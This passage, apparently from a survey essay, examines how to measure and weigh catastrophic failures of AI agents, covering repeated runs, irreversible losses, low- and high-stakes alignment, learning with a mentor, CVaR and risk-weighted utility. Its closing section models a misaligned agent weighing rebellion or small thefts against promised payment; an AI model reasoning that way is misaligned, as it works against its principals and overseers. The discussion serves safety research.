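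With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would still make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path chosen without regard to the two squares is as likely to be near the bad one as the good one. An agent that averages 7.4 is therefore η-catastrophic only for η up to about 0.05, while one that averages 3.9 is η-catastrophic for η up to 0.5.

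Little is at stake in moving around a grid, so Marklund and colleagues also discuss Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. In their example, the world has a billion cells and 440 kinds of block, and a person has spent a long time building a city in it. One very simple distribution puts a random block in every cell and another fills every cell with air, and either would destroy the city. By their count, a program for the random blocks needs only 12 symbols, and they argue that no program that short could describe a city anyone would want.

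Such a program could not describe the world the designer most detests either. In their example, she is afraid of spiders, and the worst possible city is full of spider-shaped buildings. The orthogonal value is therefore far better than the value a malicious agent would leave, which answers their objection to using the worst policy as a reference point.

They considered other lower reference points. One was the result a very capable agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to human preferences, much like the primordial value in their paper on fixed objectives. They dropped it because it depends on what such an agent would do, which isn't obvious. Another was the value of random actions. In Minecraft, random actions hardly change anything, so this value is close to the baseline, but in a more fragile environment they might destroy everything.

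The orthogonal value has its own weakness, because simplicity depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the ideal city is the simplest state. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological and expect all common languages to support their argument, but they leave open whether there is a deeper reason why common languages would do so.

The baseline, which is the principal's expected return without her own agent, could cause more trouble in practice. If a rival company would deploy a destructive agent anyway, the baseline is already low, so her agent could be just as destructive and still not count as catastrophic.

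*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* also uses the term "η-catastrophic", but with a different meaning. There, η is a level of human value, set without reference to a baseline, and the average value ends up at or below η as optimisation grows ever stronger. A lower η is therefore worse in that paper, whereas a higher η is worse in Marklund and colleagues' definition.

### An average can hide the catastrophe

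Both definitions apply to an average. Marklund and colleagues call theirs *ex ante* because it averages over everything the designer is uncertain about before she builds the agent.

Suppose another environment has the same reference values as the grid, 7.8 and 0. An agent there yields 9 in 99% of runs and 0 in the other 1%. Its average is 8.91, which is above the baseline of 7.8, so its performance is not catastrophic at any η. Yet in 1% of runs it undoes everything people have built. That chance could rise to about 13% before the average fell to the baseline.

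The definition therefore suits the case these researchers mainly worry about, in which a capable agent with the wrong objective usually causes disaster. If disaster is rare, we can keep their reference values and apply them to single runs. In the earlier example, the best policy was worth 100 and having no agent was worth 60. If the orthogonal value is 0, an agent can lose up to 40 without leaving the principal worse off than having no agent would. A run halfway between the baseline and the orthogonal value is worth 30, so its loss is 70. The principal can set *c* at 70 and ask how often a run loses at least that much.

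She should compare the answer with the chance of ending up at or below 30 with no agent deployed. The baseline is an average, and some runs can fall that far below it through bad luck even without an agent.

### A million runs

An agent may run a million times, so even a small risk per run can add up. If each run has a probability *p* of catastrophe and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For agent B, which has a risk of one in a million per run, this chance is about 1% over 10,000 runs and 63% over a million. To keep it to 1% over a million runs, B would need a risk of about one in 100 million per run.

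Copies of an agent share the same weights, so they may all fail together, as agent C's runs did in an earlier example. If agent B's one-in-a-million risk is the chance that training left a flaw shared by every copy, the chance of any disaster over a million runs is still one in a million. But if the flaw is there, every run ends in disaster.

Which case is better depends on how many disasters the principal can survive. If a single one would ruin her, she is better off with the shared flaw, since her chance of ruin is one in a million instead of 63%. If she can survive nine disasters but not ten, she is better off with independent failures, because the chance of ten or more is only about one in nine million, while her chance of ruin from the shared flaw is still one in a million.

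Most real systems fall between these extremes, and developers seldom know how strongly the failures of different copies are related. The chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than *n* × *p*, however the failures are related. This upper bound is 0.1% for 1,000 runs of B, but 100% for a million runs, which gives the principal no information.

Small losses can also accumulate. Agent A loses 10 in every run, so it will have lost 100,000 after 10,000 runs. This is not a catastrophe if the business earns enough in the meantime to cover the losses, but if they all come out of a fixed reserve of 100,000, A's catastrophe probability over those runs is 100%. The principal therefore needs to decide whether the threshold applies to each run or to the total over some period.

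### Losses that nobody can undo

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.999 and a 0.001 probability of failure per step. Without failures, its expected return would be 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000. If a failure removes only that step's reward, the expected return falls to 999. If a failure ends everything, the agent earns later rewards only if it has survived until then, so the expected return is 1/(1 − 0.999 × 0.999), or about 500. At the same failure rate, irreversible failures reduce the expected return about 500 times as much.

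The discounted figure still makes the agent look better than many people would judge it to be. The agent has about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps, yet it keeps half of its value because the discount gives steps that far ahead almost no weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same agent would lose only 9% of its value, and with 0.99999 it would lose 99%. A principal who cares about survival in the distant future should therefore look at the probability of catastrophe over the whole period as well as the discounted return.

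Irreversible losses are also a problem for learning. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error, which lets an algorithm try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. This assumption fails in their "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't find out which is which without risking permanent ruin.

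Some theorists avoid the problem by resetting the agent from time to time, or by assuming that it can always get back to any state. Others change what regret means. They compare the agent with the best policy starting from the states the agent has actually reached. An agent that has entered Hell then has no further regret, because all its actions there are equally bad. A guarantee of low regret in this sense is no protection against ruin. (Expected regret as defined earlier does count the ruin, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start.)

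### Low stakes and high stakes

The average is a good enough measure when the principal can recover from any mistake in time. Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. This requires that AI systems be unable to quickly seize control or corrupt their own training. If they start to behave badly, people can collect new data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens. If the agent starts to face different kinds of decisions, the problem is then only temporary, because the agent can learn from the new decisions as they arrive.

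His formal version uses two quantities, ρ and *k*. ρ is the most that a single decision can change expected utility, assuming that the AI is aligned from then on. Since this includes later effects, one irreversible mistake can make ρ enormous. *k* is the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes account of the latest one. Over T decisions, the goal is for total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant multiple of ρ*k*√T. The limit on the average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρ*k*/√T, which shrinks as T grows.

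Suppose retraining takes 100 decisions, and the constant is left out. If the loss from any one decision is at most 1, the allowed shortfall is 0.1 per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 over 100 million. If the loss can reach 1,000,000, as with agent B, the allowed shortfall over a million decisions is 100,000 per decision, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 10²⁰ decisions. Over far fewer decisions than that, the guarantee is useless, and the principal may not survive long enough to benefit from the long-run average.

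The bound has been proved only for simple (convex) learning problems. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. He also says he chose the low-stakes setting partly because he knew how to define it, while he could not yet define the other half of the problem, handling catastrophes.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler uses this division to explain why alignment is hard, and credits Christiano with it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the low-stakes regime as one where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance. In the high-stakes regime, catastrophic outcomes are possible and the aim is to avoid the worst failures. For the high-stakes regime they propose adversarial training, in which developers generate examples that make the model fail and then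 train it on them.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, things can still get worse gradually, without any single catastrophic decision. Agent A's small losses could ruin a principal in this way if nobody noticed them.

One commenter on the post later argued that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, but did not expect anything close to a formal proof. If that is right, most of the remaining danger comes from abrupt and irreversible failures, and the probability of catastrophe becomes more important relative to the average. But the commenter gives no measurements, and the danger of gradual decline depends on whether people can judge an AI's work when they don't understand it.

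### Catastrophic decisions

*Learning with catastrophes* covers the high-stakes case. During training, an "oracle" can examine any record of what an agent observed and did and decide whether it is catastrophic. For a weak AI, the oracle could be a person. A powerful AI might take harmful actions that look innocent, so Christiano thinks the oracle would have to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent.

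The judge should mark a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation we could fairly expect it to handle. This differs from P(L ≥ *c*), which depends only on outcomes. If an earthquake flattens the warehouse, the loss is above the threshold even though the agent did nothing wrong. Switching off the fire alarms is a catastrophic decision even if there is no fire that night and nothing is lost.

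A commenter gave a reason for judging actions as well as outcomes. If the environment can produce any observation regardless of what the agent does, it can produce observations that the judge would call catastrophic. No policy is then safe if only outcomes are judged, which contradicts the assumption in Christiano's model that some policy never causes a catastrophe.

Looking at decisions can also make testing easier. Suppose the agent switches off the alarms on one night in a thousand, and fires break out independently on one night in a thousand. The probability of a fire with the alarms off is one in a million per night, but testers who can recognise the bad decision have a good chance of seeing it within a few thousand nights.

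The developer could make an agent safe before letting it act if she could ask the judge an unlimited number of questions. She would run the agent in every possible environment, and whenever it behaved catastrophically, add that record to its training data with a reward of −1 and start again. The process eventually ends if the agent is a competent learner, but searching every environment would take impossibly long. Christiano suggests replacing the search with a second AI that plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. The agent may act for real only after this opponent has failed a set number of times in a row. He doubts this would be enough on its own, since the opponent might miss situations that occur in reality.

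### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent whose objective is to minimise the probability of catastrophe. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff for a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

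The runs don't have to be independent, because each factor is conditional on the agent having survived so far. If agent B has a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that shows up in every run, its first factor is 0.999999. Surviving the first run proves that the flaw isn't there, so every later factor is 1 and the product stays at 0.999999 for any number of runs.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The usual standard in learning theory is that the average regret per round approaches zero, which is too weak here. If the average chance of catastrophe per round falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, it might average 0.001 per round over a million rounds, and a catastrophe at some point would be almost certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help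 in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality we can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. It therefore has to learn from the mentor. The researchers assume local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, with an extra risk of at most a constant times the distance between the situations. Under this assumption, a warehouse agent that knows how to stack one kind of crate can stack a slightly larger kind at little extra risk.

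Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million sections and 100 million rounds, and the agent may ask 10,000 times. At least 99% of the sections remain unknown, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. With the constant set to 1, no wrong action has a risk above one in two million. But the agent makes about 50 million mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about four in a million, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

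The task becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough for an ordinary online learner to learn. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and usually follows a policy chosen according to these weights. It asks for help occasionally at random, and also whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor has shown it the action it is about to take.

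The weights keep mistakes rare, and the rule about unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each mistake. If a single number describes each situation, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes over a million rounds. Each adds a risk of at most about one in 10,000, so the total risk is at most about 1%. The agent asks for help in about 100,000 of the rounds.

This becomes much harder when describing a situation takes more numbers. With one number, the bound on total regret halves when the agent runs for 8 times as many rounds, and the bound on the share of rounds in which it asks for help halves after 64 times as many. With ten numbers, these figures become about 2 million and 4 trillion. Real situations would usually need far more than ten. A compact description would help, and the agent can use any description in which local generalization holds, but somebody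 has to find a compact one or assume that it exists.

A principal also wants an agent to do more than avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues (2025) add ordinary rewards and let the agent's actions permanently affect the situations it meets later. The agent never gets a reset and may never see the same situation twice. They prove that its average reward can still approach the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. If the mentor avoids ruin, the agent's chance of early ruin must then also approach zero, because ruin would reduce its reward at every later step.

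The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the general model also earns high reward. The agent doesn't know which departures from the mentor are dangerous, so, roughly speaking, it must follow the mentor closely everywhere to have such a guarantee. In a particular environment, by contrast, an idle agent might avoid catastrophe and earn nothing.

In both papers, the agent can be only about as safe as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per round has a 63% chance of causing at least one over a million rounds, and an agent that behaves the same way has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the application if there is no such mentor.

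## Arguments for and against giving bad outcomes extra weight

Maximum loss and CVaR give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational principal should want this. Some hold that using expected regret already makes her as cautious as she needs to be, so an extra penalty for the worst outcomes counts them twice.

### Why the average might be enough

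The argument rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
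- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X.

We can then give every outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The argument for expected regret goes as follows:

1. The principal's preferences among policies satisfy the axioms, so she has a utility function of this kind.
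2. The losses in the calculation are in units of that utility.
3. Her expected loss is finite, and the probabilities in it are the ones she believes.
4. She therefore prefers the policy with the lower expected loss, and a rule with a tail penalty will sometimes choose a policy she likes less.

According to this argument, the utilities should reflect any caution. Suppose the principal prefers agent A's certain loss of 10 to agent B's gamble. If the figures for small losses are right, she must regard B's disaster as a loss of more than 9 million, not 1 million. At exactly 9 million, B's expected loss is 10 and she is indifferent between the agents. But B's CVaR at 1% is then about 901, so a developer using CVaR would accept a certain loss of up to about 901 per run on her behalf to avoid B's gamble, when she would accept a loss of only 10.

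### Losses in the wrong units

The second premise often fails because developers usually measure outcomes in money or by a classifier's score, not by the principal's utility. If a large loss would close the company, the average amount of money lost understates the harm, and a tail penalty may seem a reasonable correction.

However, the penalty is a poor substitute for better utilities. Suppose the agents' losses are in money, and the true harm from losing *m* is *m* + *m*²/100,000. The expected harm is about 10 for agent A, 12 for B and 5 for C, so C is best and B is worst. But CVaR at 1%, applied to the money, ranks C worst. The harm formula gives extra weight to large losses, whereas CVaR gives extra weight to the worst 1% of a policy's outcomes, even if the losses there are small. For C, that loss is only 500.

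The probability of catastrophe satisfies the independence axiom, because it is the expected value of a score that is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else. But few principals consider all catastrophes equally bad and all other outcomes equally good.

### A choice that reverses after a coin toss

CVaR violates the independence axiom. Suppose a warehouse agent must choose between a certain loss of 4 and a fair coin flip that loses either 0 or 6. With a tail fraction of 50%, the certain loss has a CVaR of 4. The coin flip has a CVaR of 6, because its worst half is the side that loses 6, so the agent chooses the certain loss.

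Now suppose an earlier coin toss has an even chance of cancelling any loss, whichever option the agent has chosen. The certain loss becomes a 50% chance of losing 4, and its CVaR is still 4. The gamble becomes a 25% chance of losing 6 and a 75% chance of losing nothing. The worst half of its outcomes is now split evenly between losing 6 and losing nothing, so its CVaR is 3.

| | Certain loss of 4 | Gamble between 0 and 6 |
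|---|---|---|
| CVaR before the first coin | 4 | 3 |
| CVaR after the first coin, if it cancels nothing | 4 | 6 |
| Expected loss before the first coin | 2 | 1.5 |
| Expected loss after the first coin, if it cancels nothing | 4 | 3 |

Before the first coin toss, the agent plans to gamble. If the first toss doesn't cancel the loss, the agent abandons the plan and takes the certain loss, although it has learned nothing about the second coin. An agent that minimises expected loss chooses the gamble both before and after the first toss.

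Someone could make money from this reversal. Suppose the agent starts with the certain loss. Before the first toss, it would pay 0.5 to swap this for the gamble. If the toss cancels the loss, the agent has lost 0.5 instead of nothing. If it doesn't, the agent would pay another 0.5 to swap back, and would have lost 5 instead of 4. Philosophers call a series of trades like this, which leaves the agent worse off either way, a money pump.

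*Money-Pump Arguments* uses such cases to defend completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality, and offers a weaker defence of continuity. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, describes independence as the contested axiom of the four and the one the theorem depends on most. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson points out that independence has several versions, which require different assumptions to defend in this way.

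This assumes that the agent chooses again after the first toss. If it foresees the reversal, it can refuse the first trade, but it must then accept a plan it ranks below the gamble. It could also bind itself to the original plan. People find this hard, but a developer can choose a policy before deployment by its CVaR over the whole run and then leave it fixed. The agent will then gamble after the first toss because it follows that policy. The reversal returns if the developer recalculates the CVaR halfway through and updates the policy.

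A different remedy is to apply CVaR at each step, working backwards from the end. After the first toss, the gamble counts as a loss of 6, so before the toss the agent faces an even chance of losing 6 or nothing, which also has a CVaR of 6. The agent then prefers the certain loss throughout. This removes the inconsistency but makes the agent far more pessimistic over many steps. For example, a disaster that happens only if ten fair coins all land badly has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Ordinary CVaR at 50% counts 1/512 of the loss, while the step-by-step version counts all of it.

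### Buchak's defence of risk aversion

Not everyone accepts that breaking independence is irrational. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that people differ in how much they care about what happens in the worse cases, as well as in their utilities and probabilities. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), puts a gamble's outcomes in order from worst to best and builds up its value in steps:

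REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *u*₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, *u*₂ that of the next worst, and *p*₂ the chance of doing at least as well as *u*₂. The risk function *r* determines how much weight an improvement gets when it isn't certain. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement that happens half the time gets only a quarter of its full weight. (The value is then the expected utility of the worse of two independent tries.)

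In Buchak's example, a man chooses between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so he should join it under the ordinary theory. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², its value is 3.10 and he should take the stable job. With *r*(*p*) = √*p*, its value is 4.88 and he should join the start-up. All three calculations use the same utilities and probabilities.

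The best-known evidence that people reason like this is the Allais paradox. The version in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, has three prizes, which we can call Bad, OK and Good:

| Chance | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | OK | OK | Bad | Bad |
| 10% | OK | Good | OK | Good |
| 1% | OK | Bad | OK | Bad |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. Under expected utility, no assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If Bad is worth 0 and OK is worth 1, preferring L1 to L2 requires Good to be worth less than 1.1, while preferring L4 to L3 requires it to be worth more than 1.1. REU can fit both preferences. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and Good worth 2, it gives L1 a value of 1 and L2 a value of 0.990, and it gives L4 a value of 0.020 and L3 a value of 0.012.

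Buchak accounts for these people's preferences without calling them irrational or describing the prizes in more detail (say, by adding the disappointment of giving up a certain prize) to make expected utility fit. She proves that if someone's preferences satisfy a weaker set of axioms, they determine a probability function, a utility function (up to its zero point and unit) and a risk function. The utility function then doesn't include the person's attitude to risk, so giving bad outcomes extra weight doesn't count that attitude twice. Anyone who insists that it does is assuming the independence axiom, which is the point in dispute.

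The developer can still count risk aversion twice by getting the utilities from the wrong questions. The figure of 9 million for agent B's disaster came from the principal's choice between a certain loss and a gamble, so it may already reflect her aversion to risk. Applying a risk function to it would then count that aversion again.

CVaR is a special case of Buchak's rule, with a risk function that is zero up to 1 − β and then rises in a straight line to 1. Her defence therefore covers a principal who uses CVaR, but it permits risk aversion without requiring it, and it doesn't single out CVaR. Milder risk functions give very rare disasters little extra weight. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the risk-weighted losses are 10 for agent A, about 3 for B and 9.95 for C, which rank the agents in the same order as the expected losses. To put A ahead of B, the principal would need something like *r*(*p*)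 = *p*¹⁰. The start-up would then be worth only 1.32 to her, barely more than its value if it fails.

The main reply to Buchak is that such preferences lead to bad sequences of choices. Briggs (2020) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that REU can lead someone to adopt a strategy when another available strategy would have turned out better in every possible state of the world. The sure-thing principle is a form of independence that lets people ignore whatever their options have in common. CVaR violates this principle, so a developer using it to compare two agents can't look only at the situations where they behave differently, because the losses they share affect which outcomes fall in the tail. Buchak maintains that the objection fails but concedes that it shows some drawbacks of her theory.

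Another objection is that REU comes close to expected utility when people judge many gambles together. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², agent C's risk-weighted loss is 9.95 for one run but only about 5.9 per run over 1,000 independent runs, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The expected loss is 5 per run. If all the runs fail together, luck doesn't cancel out, and the risk-weighted loss stays at 9.95 per run however many there are.

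*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) criticises both theories for not allowing attitudes to risk that depend on the size of the stakes. It also criticises REU for violating "betweenness", the principle that someone who is indifferent between two options should not mind picking one at random. CVaR violates it too. At a tail fraction of 50%, a certain loss of 3 and a 25% chance of losing 6 both have a CVaR of 3. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has a CVaR of 3.75, so a principal who uses CVaR would give something up to avoid a coin toss between two policies she considers equally good.

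### When the expected loss is infinite

The argument for expected regret also requires the expected loss to be finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that it might not be. He asked how much a society should give up now for one more certain unit of consumption in about two centuries. An extra unit is worth most to people who have almost nothing, so the answer depends heavily on the chance that consumption collapses.

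If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve of known width, the average value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite. But we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the widths that remain possible gives a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has much heavier tails. The chance of a collapse then falls only as a power of its severity, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with severity, so the average is infinite. Weitzman called the general result the dismal theorem.

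More data does not solve the problem, because it only raises the severity at which chance times harm becomes large. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the chance of a disaster of severity *s* is 1/*s*¹⁰ and the harm it does is *e*ˢ. Chance times harm is about 0.000002 at a severity of 10, but about 53,000 at 50. Further observations might reduce the chance to 1/*s*²⁰. The product is then tiny at a severity of 50, but at 100 it is about 2,700 and rising.

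Weitzman made the answer finite by assuming a floor below which consumption cannot fall. He tied the floor to the amount people would pay to reduce their risk of death. If they value a life at 100 times a person's consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1%. With the degree of risk aversion he uses, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much at the lower floor as at the higher one, so the result depends on a floor whose level nobody knows well.

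The theorem supports part of the case for expected utility. Weitzman remarks that a separate aversion to unknown probabilities may be unnecessary, since properly averaging over them already produces great caution. But adding a tail penalty doesn't solve the problem of an infinite expected loss, because CVaR is then infinite too.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions, that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and that the tail is heavy enough for the degree of risk aversion. He looked for such a tail in ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The chance of a fall shrank roughly as a power of its size, with an exponent of about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst. With an exponent of 3, the average would be infinite only if people's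 relative risk aversion were at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

This is useful evidence about national disasters, but the rest of the world could still trade with each of those countries and send aid. The sample can't include a collapse of the whole world economy. The figure for the worst falls also rests on very few cases.

Nordhaus also objected that an infinite loss need not affect a decision. If no available policy can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, the loss they cause is the same under every policy and doesn't affect which one is best. To test whether the tail matters, he suggested repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer events. For example, a building code that considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance might keep houses 100 metres from a fault. If including the 0.1% and 0.01% earthquakes barely changes the distance, the tail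 hardly matters. If the distance keeps growing to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best policy.

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that bounding utility or cutting off the tail would remove the infinity, but the result would then depend on the details of the bound or cutoff. He also doubted that people could wait to see how bad climate change became and then correct course, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years, and about 20% after 1,000. Waiting would make more sense for a pollutant that clears quickly, such as ozone.

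Later work partly supported both men. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put heavy-tailed distributions into a climate-economy model and found that estimates of welfare depended strongly on the tail. But under some plausible assumptions, the tail did not dominate, and the weight given to future generations still mattered. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

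### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected loss can also seem to give disasters too much weight. Nordhaus imagines a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, we should pay however small the chance of a strike, even one in 10^1,000,000. Minimizing maximum loss leads to the same conclusion.

A tiny chance of an enormous loss can also decide a comparison between agents. Suppose someone claims that agent A has a one in 10²⁰ chance of causing a loss of 10²². This adds 100 to A's expected loss and makes it look far worse than agent B. No test could check a probability that small, and someone else could invent an equally unlikely disaster for B. The ranking would then depend on who had imagined the larger loss.

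Capping the loss assigned to any outcome prevents this, because a tiny chance of a bounded loss is a tiny expected loss. But it also makes the principal reckless when losses are near the cap. Suppose she scores the loss of *x* lives as 1 − *e*^(−*x*/1,000,000), which never exceeds 1. A certain loss of five million lives scores 0.9933. A 99.3% chance of losing all eight billion people has a lower expected score, 0.993, so she would choose it. A higher cap moves this problem to larger numbers of deaths, but it also lets smaller probabilities dominate the expected loss.

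She could instead ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. The result then depends on how she divides up the possibilities. A disaster with a one in 1,000 chance disappears from the calculation if she lists its 10,000 possible causes separately, each with a chance of one in 10 million. A risk below the cut-off for one run can also be large over millions of runs.

Ignoring small probabilities breaks independence too. Suppose agent B's disaster would be a loss of 20 million, so the principal prefers A. If a fair coin will decide whether she deploys any agent, the chance of the disaster falls to one in two million, which is small enough for her to ignore, so she plans to use B. If the coin then favours deployment, the chance returns to one in a million and she switches back to A.

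Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposes a practical compromise in which American regulators would not dismiss a risk merely because its probability is below an arbitrary cut-off. When a decision rests on an uncertain, tiny probability of a huge cost, they would also defend the decision in words as well as by calculation. This makes it harder to hide a doubtful number, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on a risk such as an asteroid strike.

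### Probabilities that nobody knows

The remaining doubt about the argument for expected regret is whether the probabilities it requires can be calculated. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some matters, such as the prospect of a European war, there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability. Phillips-Robins quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who extend this to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots". If they are right, the principal can't calculate an expected loss, and the maximin rule becomes attractive because it requires only a list of what could happen. Many versions of the precautionary principle similarly call for strong action against extreme threats even when their probability is unknown.

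Critics reply that the principal can't avoid acting on some probability. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event. Someone who says that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway, but takes the subway to work, is acting as if the chance were small. A related argument is that a person whose betting odds violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. She could decline to bet, but Phillips-Robins points out that neither she nor a government can decline to make everyday decisions.

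In Friedman's argument, the principal's choice implies only a range for the chance of disaster. If she picks agent B over agent A, she acts as if the chance were below about nine in a million, and if she picks A, she acts as if it were above that. She may have no good grounds for the range her choice implies. The argument still counts against maximin, because maximin would pick A even if she were sure that the chance was below one in a trillion.

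The precautionary principle also doesn't determine what to do when every option could end in catastrophe. Refusing to deploy an agent might prevent a disaster, or it might leave people without a vaccine the agent would have found. Phillips-Robins rejects the principle for extreme risks partly because it is indeterminate, and prefers cost-benefit analysis with its uncertainties stated openly.

Averaging over uncertain probabilities can lead to quite cautious choices. Suppose the principal is 99% sure that B's chance of disaster is one in a million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in 1,000. The average probability is about 11 in a million, so B's expected loss is about 12 and she should choose A. If she used only her best guess, she would get an expected loss of 2 and choose B. A choice that seems to reflect a special penalty for uncertainty may therefore follow from calculating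 expected loss correctly.

### Cautious evaluators and cautious agents

These arguments concern how a principal should judge an agent's policy. Whether the agent itself should be risk-averse is a separate question. Suppose an evaluator measures expected regret, and an agent uses CVaR at 50% to choose between the certain loss of 4 and the gamble between 0 and 6. The agent takes the certain loss, which makes the principal's expected loss 1 higher than under the gamble, so the evaluator would count the agent's caution as a small misalignment. Likewise, an evaluator who uses CVaR can prefer a risk-neutral agent if that agent's policy has a better tail.

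*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI agents cautious about their own resources by paying them for their work and training them to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such an agent might prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have the wrong goals, it would have a reason to accept a modest payment instead of risking a rebellion.

The proposed utility for an agent with wealth *w* is 1 − *e*^(−α*w*), where a larger α means more risk aversion. Suppose the agent gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. A risk-neutral agent would cooperate only if promised about 98% of the universe. With α = 0.01, a promise worth about $394 is enough, which is roughly 10 cents a day at a 10% discount rate. With α = 0.000001, the promise must be worth about $3.94 million.

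More risk aversion isn't always better. The agent with α = 0.01 would rather cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 than try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, but if α is above about 0.07, it prefers to steal. Raising α makes a long-shot rebellion even less attractive to the agent, but it makes small, safe thefts more attractive.

This sort of agent still maximises an expected utility, so it satisfies independence. The proposal recommends it over an agent with rank-dependent preferences, the family that includes Buchak's rule. The agent's wealth also doesn't affect its attitude to a given gamble, so it doesn't become more willing to take risks as people pay it.

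The agent's risk aversion protects the principal only while actions that would be catastrophic for her are also a gamble for the agent. If the agent is 99% sure that a rebellion would succeed and only 51% sure of being paid, no payment will make it cooperate, however risk-averse it is. The proposal therefore relies on making deals with AIs before they become that powerful and using their help to align later ones.

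## Estimating rare catastrophic failures from limited tests

Whichever measure a principal prefers, she needs probabilities to calculate it. For a real agent, she usually estimates them by running it many times and recording what it does, but this works badly if the failures she fears are too rare to appear in the tests.

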